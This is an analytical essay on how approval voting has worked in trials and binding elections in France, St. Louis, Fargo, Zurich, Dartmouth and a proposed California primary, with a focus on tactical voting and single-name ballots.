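The approval ballots in these trials did not affect who was elected, so voters had no tactical reason to add or withhold an approval. The trials are therefore a better guide to which candidates people find acceptable than to how they would vote if approvals counted.

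Participants in 2007 were selective with their approvals even though nothing was at stake. In 5,231 cases they gave a candidate the middle grade and withheld approval, and in only 2,095 did they give the middle grade and approve. Baujard and Igersheim conclude that most people use approvals to reward their favourites, not to mark everyone they can tolerate. Blocking a candidate requires voters to approve others they merely tolerate, which is how many of B's supporters in the hundred-voter example might see A. Some would presumably approve A once they saw that C could win, but a trial gives them no reason to.

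Tactical voting could also have raised or lowered the 2007 scores. If polls had shown Bayrou narrowly ahead of Royal, the Royal supporters among the 577 people who approved both would have dropped Bayrou under the leader rule, while Sarkozy supporters who preferred Bayrou to Royal would have added him. The trial ballots don't show which group was larger.

In *Incentivized choice in large-scale voting experiments*, Artiga Gonzalez, Granic and colleagues (2024) tested whether a financial incentive changes how people vote. In a representative Dutch sample of 1,240 people, the winning party received a donation. The incentive had no effect, and approval voting again helped smaller and centrist parties. Participants evidently answer seriously without a reward. The result is weaker evidence about tactical voting, because most voters care much less about a donation than about who governs them, and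 one ballot in 1,240 rarely decides which party gets the donation.

Candidates in the trials also campaigned only for the official vote, so nobody had a reason to tell supporters to mark only one name on the approval ballot, as Nagel fears rival candidates would, or to propose exchanging approvals with an ally. Parties might have fielded different candidates if approvals had counted.

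## Binding elections by approval voting

Few electorates have used approval voting in binding elections. Two American cities, St. Louis, Missouri, and Fargo, North Dakota, have done so, and the difference between their rules affects tactics. St. Louis uses approval votes to choose two finalists for a later runoff, while Fargo used them to fill offices directly until the state banned the method.

### St. Louis

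St. Louis votes so heavily for Democrats that the party's primary used to decide who became mayor. In 2017 Lyda Krewson, who is white, won it with 32 percent of the vote against three prominent Black candidates, including Tishaura Jones, who came second with 30 percent. MCI Maps' *“Approval Voting” in the St. Louis Mayoral Election* (2021) links the demand for reform to that result. In November 2020, 68 percent of voters backed Proposition D, which made city elections non-partisan and let people approve any number of candidates in the March primary. The top two then meet in an April runoff.

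St Louis's first mayoral primary under approval voting, in March 2021, produced 44,571 ballots and 69,661 approvals, or 1.56 per ballot, according to approval.vote's *St Louis, MO Mayor*. Tishaura Jones led with approval on 57.0 percent of ballots, followed by Cara Spencer, the other progressive, with 46.4 percent, Lewis Reed with 38.6 and Andrew Jones with 14.4. Tishaura Jones narrowly beat Spencer in the runoff.

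These totals give little information about individual ballots. By the counts in Electowiki's *2021 St. Louis mayoral election*, Tishaura Jones and Spencer together had 1,476 more approvals than there were ballots, so at least that many people approved both, and possibly many times more. If nobody left the ballot blank, the totals are consistent with anywhere from 44 to 79 percent of voters approving only one candidate.

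approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* uses the March 2025 primary's cast vote records, which list the marks on each ballot without identifying the voter. Voters cast 34,945 ballots with 48,908 approvals, or 1.4 per ballot. Tishaura Jones was by then the sitting mayor.

| Candidate | Share of ballots | Approvers who marked nobody else | Also approved Spencer | Also approved T. Jones | Also approved Butler | Also approved A. Jones |
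|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara Spencer | 68.2% | 61.2% | – | 13.1% | 22.1% | 13.4% |
| Tishaura Jones | 33.2% | 58.0% | 26.9% | – | 20.1% | 4.3% |
| Michael Butler | 24.9% | 15.6% | 60.6% | 26.9% | – | 25.1% |
| Andrew Jones | 13.6% | 16.9% | 67.1% | 10.4% | 45.7% | – |

Overall, 67.2 percent of voters marked one name, 26.1 percent marked two, 6.3 percent marked three and 0.4 percent marked all four. The overall share of single-name ballots is higher than the share for any candidate because the table counts a ballot once for each name marked, so ballots with several names appear in several rows.

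Voters approved Spencer and Butler together on about 15 percent of all ballots, more than any other pair. About 9 percent approved Spencer and Tishaura Jones together, and about as many approved Spencer and Andrew Jones. Only 1.4 percent approved both Joneses.

Ballots approving three of the four candidates are the closest thing in these records to votes against somebody. There were 2,200 of them, and the breakdown by candidate implies that about 1,420, or about 4 percent of the electorate, left out only the mayor, Tishaura Jones. Roughly 590 left out Andrew Jones, and very few left out Spencer or Butler. Many voters who marked only Spencer may have wanted the mayor out just as much, but their ballots don't show it.

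### What the runoff changes

The top two candidates in the March primary advance to the runoff, and finishing first brings no further advantage. An approval mark therefore matters only if it changes which two advance, usually by deciding who finishes second.

In 2025 the race for second place was between the mayor, Tishaura Jones, and Butler, who finished 2,911 approvals behind. About 14,600 people had approved only Spencer, and if a fifth of them had also approved Butler, Jones would have been eliminated in March. They had little reason to do so if they expected Spencer to beat Jones in April, as she did. Voters had even less reason to add a name in the comptroller's race on the same day. Two of the three candidates had 49.6 and 48.0 percent approval and the third had 25.4 percent, according to approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Comptroller* (2025). At least 77 percent of voters marked only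 one name.

A runoff also greatly reduces the need for blocking approvals. Even if all hundred voters mark only their favourite, A reaches the runoff and beats C there, as in a two-round Brazilian town. In a three-way race, a Condorcet loser cannot win the runoff against either opponent, provided the same people vote both times. Opponents of C can therefore approve only their favourite at much less risk than in a single round.

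But the runoff also tempts voters to choose their candidate's opponent. B would lose a runoff against A but win one against C by 55 to 45. If B looks sure of a place and A and C are competing for the other, B's supporters do best by approving B and C and leaving out A. That ballot has a gap, which can never help in a single-round approval election with three candidates. The tactic is also risky, since a few late changes of mind could let C win the runoff. The St. Louis records can't show whether anyone voted this way, because they contain no rankings.

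It is also unsafe to assume that turnout was the same in both rounds. MCI Maps found that turnout in the 2021 runoff was one and a half to two times as high in many white wards as in the northern wards where Jones was strongest.

### Fargo

Fargo adopted approval voting in November 2018 by 30,092 votes to 17,282, according to Oxendahl's legislative testimony (2025). The city had been electing commissioners from crowded fields, and in 2016 two of them won with 15 and 16 percent of the vote (MPR News, *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo’s novel voting system*, 2026). Fargo then used approval voting in the 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections, with no runoff.

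The table combines approval.vote's *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2020 and 2024) and *Fargo, ND Mayor* (2022). The last column shows each winner's share of all approvals cast.

| Contest | Named candidates | Ballots | Approvals per ballot | Winners' share of ballots | Winners' share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2020 (two seats) | 7 | 18,805 | 2.28 | 55.3%, 52.6% | 24.3%, 23.1% |
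| Mayor, 2022 | 7 | 15,090 | 1.59 | 64.6% | 40.8% |
| Commission, 2024 (two seats) | 7 | 14,781 | 2.21 | 46.3%, 44.5% | 21.0%, 20.2% |

Fifteen candidates stood for two commission seats in Fargo in 2022, and voters approved 2.90 of them on average, according to *Fargo's Second Approval Voting Election Runs Smoothly* (Hamlin, 2022). Neither winner reached 50 percent approval. Hamlin, who co-founded a group that campaigns for approval voting, reports 1.37 approvals per ballot in that year's mayoral race, but dividing the number of approvals by the number of ballots gives 1.59.

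Supporters of the change often compare the winners' shares before and after it. AP's *North Dakota governor signs bill doing away with Fargo’s unusual voting system* reports that the winning commission candidates had 18 and 16.5 percent in 2018, and 46 and 44.5 percent in 2024. These percentages have different denominators. In 2018 each voter could cast two votes for the two seats, and the figures are shares of all votes, so a candidate with 18 percent could have had the support of up to 36 percent of voters. The 2024 figures are shares of ballots. As shares of all approvals, which is how the state reported the results in 2020 and 2022, the 2024 winners had 21.0 and 20.2 percent, only a few points more than in 2018.

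Comparing winners' shares of all votes cast is unfair to approval voting, because extra marks enlarge the total and shrink each winner's share. Comparing their shares of voters is fairer, but extra marks raise almost every candidate's share even if nobody's opinions have changed. Neither figure shows whether the change of rule elected different people, because that depends on how the same voters would have used one or two votes.

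In April 2025 the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025) banned approval and ranked-choice voting in all elections in the state. Its sponsor, Ben Koppelman, argued that approval voting favours candidates who avoid taking hard stances, and Fargo's mayor said the system had worked for the city.

Fargo's first election after the ban, in June 2026, allows a rough check. The two winners of commission seats took 17.6 and 17.2 percent of the votes, according to Vote FMWF's *North Dakota Election Results*. If about as many people voted in that race as in the mayoral race, which had 21,627 voters, then about 31 and 30 percent of voters chose them, compared with 46.3 and 44.5 percent for the winners in 2024. By this measure, approval voting raised winners' support by about 15 points, roughly half the rise found in the usual comparison, though different candidates stood in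 the two elections.

Before the 2026 vote the political scientist Andrew Eggers, who had estimated tactical voting in Britain with Vivyan, told MPR News that a five-way race for mayor carried a real risk of electing someone with little support. The Democrat Josh Boschee won with 46.7 percent to Michelle Turnberg's 27.7. To win, Turnberg would have needed about three-quarters of the votes that went to the other three candidates. Many of those votes were probably out of her reach, since MPR News described the field as two liberals, two conservatives and a moderate. First past the post does carry the risk Eggers described, but this result is not an example of it.

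### Several seats at once: Zurich

Fargo's commission races each filled two seats, and a voter's calculation is then different from the one for a single office. The Swiss canton of Zurich offers a better-documented case with seven seats. It elects its whole government in one district, and each voter can mark up to seven people, once each. Lachat, Laslier and Van der Straeten (2015), in *Strategic Voting under Committee Approval*, studied the election of 3 April 2011, which had nine registered candidates. (About 8 percent of votes went to people who were not registered, which the rules allow.)

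*Strategic Voting in Multi-Winner Elections with Approval Balloting* (Laslier and Van der Straeten, 2016) extends the leader rule to elections with several seats. With seven seats, voters compare the other candidates with the expected winner who has the fewest votes and the expected loser who has the most, instead of with the expected leader. In Zurich these two were the Green Martin Graf, who came seventh with 120,815 votes, and the Christian Democrat Hans Hollenstein, who missed a seat by 2,328 votes.

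If a likely winner loses a seat, Hollenstein would most likely take it, so the voter should mark each likely winner they prefer to Hollenstein. A likely loser who gains a seat would most likely take it from Graf, so the voter should mark only the likely losers they prefer to Graf. A voter who has more names to mark than votes should give priority to the candidates closest to gaining or losing a seat.

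This rule can produce a gap even for a voter who knows exactly how the race stands. For example, a voter might rate Graf at 9, Maja Ingold at 8, Mario Fehr at 6 and Hollenstein at 4. Fehr, who came first, is a likely winner whom the voter prefers to Hollenstein, so Fehr gets a mark. Ingold came last of the nine and the voter rates her below Graf, so she gets none, although the voter prefers her to Fehr. Laslier and Van der Straeten proved that such gaps can arise whenever there are at least two seats and at least two more candidates than seats. The guarantee that a well-informed approval voter need not leave a gap is therefore limited to elections for a single office.

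Lachat and colleagues tested the rule with an online survey. Their data cover 502 respondents who had voted and had rated all nine candidates from 0 to 10, which gives 4,518 decisions on whether to mark a candidate. Respondents reported their own votes. The survey did not ask who people thought would win, so the researchers assumed that everybody correctly foresaw the final scores.

The rule predicted 69 percent of the decisions, ranging from 59 to 78 percent depending on the candidate. It also predicted 4.23 marks per ballot, close to the 4.39 reported. Its main error was to predict that 12.3 percent of voters would use all seven marks, when nearly twice as many did. Laslier and Van der Straeten suspect that about a tenth of the electorate fills seven places simply because there are seven seats.

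Guessing that every respondent did what most of the sample did would have been right about 57 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent using the ratings and the tactical rule, so the ratings and the rule add something. But a voter who marks everyone they like, without considering the race, will often mark the same people as the rule. The test therefore shows that voters' decisions are compatible with the theory, but it is only weak evidence that voters make the calculation. The sample was also better informed than the electorate, whose ballots carried 3.96 marks for registered candidates on average.

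Fargo's results suggest the calculation has limits. In Laslier and Van der Straeten's equilibrium, when voters may approve any number of candidates, every winner has approvals from at least half of the voters. No winner in Fargo's 2022 or 2024 commission elections reached half. Either many voters were not following the rule, or they had different ideas about who was in contention.

Fargo returned to a system that gives each voter two votes for two seats. Laslier and Van der Straeten show that capping the number of candidates a voter can mark brings back the coordination failures of first past the post. In their example, 85 voters have two votes each for two seats, and most use both on the candidates they expect to be in contention. A newcomer whom all 85 rank first can lose because too few of them have a vote left for the newcomer.

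### Societies and Dartmouth

Professional societies took up approval voting well before any city did. *An Experiment in Approval Voting* describes a trial run alongside three of one society's elections, two with three candidates for one office and one with five candidates for two places. Approval voting would have changed the winners in two of the three. In both, a comparison of the ballots showed that the approval winner had broader support than the plurality winner.

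The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers adopted approval voting for its elections in the late 1980s and dropped it in 2002, when its executive director said that few members were using it. Critics often cite this as evidence that approval voting turns into first past the post. The evidence is weak unless we know how many candidates ran in each contest, because voters in a two-way race have no reason to mark more than one name.

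Critics could also point to two examples from Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Its alumni elected some trustees by approval voting until 2009, when they voted by 82 to 18 percent to replace it. Between 2004 and 2007, candidates nominated by petition had won four seats against slates picked by the Alumni Council. Supporters of the official nominees could have blocked a petition candidate by approving the whole slate. When a petition candidate won, they may have failed to do this, or the winner may have been more popular than any of the official nominees, and we can't tell which from a list of winners.

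Dartmouth's students began electing their president by approval voting in 2011 and stopped before the 2017 election. The student newspaper's figures for 2014 and 2016 showed that more than 80 percent of voters approved only one candidate, and several winners had less than 40 percent. These elections are the strongest support for the prediction by FairVote and Sightline that most people will mark one name. They don't show why voters did so, or whether more approvals would have changed a result.

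### What a single approval shows

A voter who marks only one name may be withholding approval from other candidates for tactical reasons, may like only that candidate, or may not know that the rule allows more. Widespread tactical withholding would confirm Nagel's fear. If voters like only one candidate, approval voting is working as intended, and if they don't know the rule, the city needs better instructions.

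A high rate of single approvals does not by itself mean that approval voting has failed. The rate was 67.2 percent in St. Louis in 2025 and 68 percent in simulations by Durand and colleagues, where the Condorcet winner almost always won. The similarity between the two rates is probably a coincidence. Under the leader rule, single approvals should come mostly from supporters of the two front-runners, while supporters of trailing candidates also approve a front-runner.

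The St. Louis ballots fit this pattern, since 91 percent of the single approvals went to the two finalists, and about 84 percent of the voters who approved Butler also approved another candidate. But sincere voting would produce similar ballots. Candidates who are many people's second choice get most of their approvals on ballots that also name another candidate, so their share of single approvals will be low.

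Ignorance of the rule cannot fully explain why many voters mark only one name. A third of St. Louis voters marked two or more names in 2025. Fargo voters averaged 2.2 to 2.9 marks for two seats, so some must have used more than the old limit of two. Hamlin reports that the city auditor received few calls about the system. Ignorance could still be more common in some places. MCI Maps found that Black wards in St. Louis gave far fewer extra approvals in 2021 than white wards, with many apparently close to one mark per voter.

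MCI Maps suggests that these voters may have rejected the new system or liked none of the other candidates. The first explanation is plausible because support for Proposition D had been weakest there, and the African American Aldermanic Caucus had opposed it. The second fits a strong preference for Tishaura Jones among voters who wanted police reform. Ward totals can't show which explanation is right, or whether these voters were instead voting tactically to help Jones finish ahead of her rivals.

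To distinguish voters who approve only one candidate for tactical reasons from those who like only one, a survey would need each voter's ratings of all the candidates, their approvals and their beliefs about the race. A tactical voter would rate a second candidate well above the worst, but withhold approval because that candidate threatened the favourite. The same voter should also approve the second candidate in a year when the worst seemed to have a real chance of winning. Someone who likes only one candidate would rate the rest low and approve only that one, whatever the state of the race.

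Cast vote records could help show whether voters marked only one name because they did not know they could mark more. St. Louis voters chose a mayor and a comptroller on the same day, so anyone who marked two names in one contest clearly knew the rule in the other. A voter who marked one name in both might not have known it, or might have had one favourite in each.

Until somebody does this, the rates from one election are a poor guide to another. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) used data from Fargo and St. Louis to estimate what approval voting would have done in Alaska, where the Democrat Mary Peltola beat two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. It concluded that Peltola would probably still have won, because too few voters would have added a second choice. That may be right, but Palin's supporters had a much stronger reason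 to add Begich than most voters in either city had to add anyone, because Fargo's contests were for two seats or had a runaway winner, and St. Louis holds a runoff.

For the same reason, these elections have hardly tested the Burr dilemma, in which two candidates with shared supporters each ask voters to approve only them, and a third candidate wins as a result. In St. Louis in 2021, two progressives with overlapping support both reached the runoff. If each had discouraged supporters from approving the other, they would probably have lost one of their two places in the runoff, but not the office. In Fargo's commission races, two allies could both win seats, and in the 2022 mayoral race Tim Mahoney had twice the approvals of the runner-up.

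There is a little evidence of the opposite behaviour from Fargo. Jed Limke, whose group had led the campaign for approval voting there, told a radio programme in 2022 that some canvassers were handing out information on more than one candidate. But Limke was not a neutral witness, and cooperation is easier with two seats to fill. The Dartmouth trustee elections were closer to the dilemma's structure because several similar nominees faced one outsider, but we would need evidence that the nominees' supporters deliberately withheld approvals from the other nominees to show that the dilemma occurred. A clear case would need a single office, no runoff, two allied candidates of similar strength and a third strong enough to beat them both if the allies' supporters stopped approving both.

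### California's proposed approval primary

California may provide a much larger trial of approval voting, though with a runoff. In its primaries for state and congressional offices, each voter marks one name and the top two candidates go on to the general election, whatever their parties. Sixty-one candidates stood for governor in the primary of 2 June 2026. The two who advanced had 28 and 24.6 percent of the vote, according to California Approves' *Approval Voting Primary Measure Filed with California Attorney General* (2026), a press release from the campaign for the measure.

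Its initiative would let voters in these primaries approve any number of candidates and would leave the general election unchanged. Winger (2026) reports in *California Initiative for Approval Voting* that the campaign received permission to circulate its petition in November 2026 and needs 546,651 signatures. The campaign hopes to put the measure to voters in November 2028.

California Approves points out that mayoral candidates in St. Louis advanced with 32 percent before approval voting, and with 57 and 68 percent after it. As in Fargo, the figures are not directly comparable, because the 32 percent comes from a party primary in which each voter had one vote. The campaign's stronger argument is that in a field of 61, a majority can scatter its votes so widely that both places in the November general election go to candidates it dislikes. Approval voting would let those voters support several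 acceptable candidates.

That would work only if enough of their approvals went to the same few candidates, and most voters in St. Louis approved only one. But St. Louis had only four candidates for mayor, and voters approved more candidates per ballot in the French trials, which had twelve and sixteen. The largest field in Fargo's approval elections had fifteen candidates, a quarter of the number who ran for governor of California.
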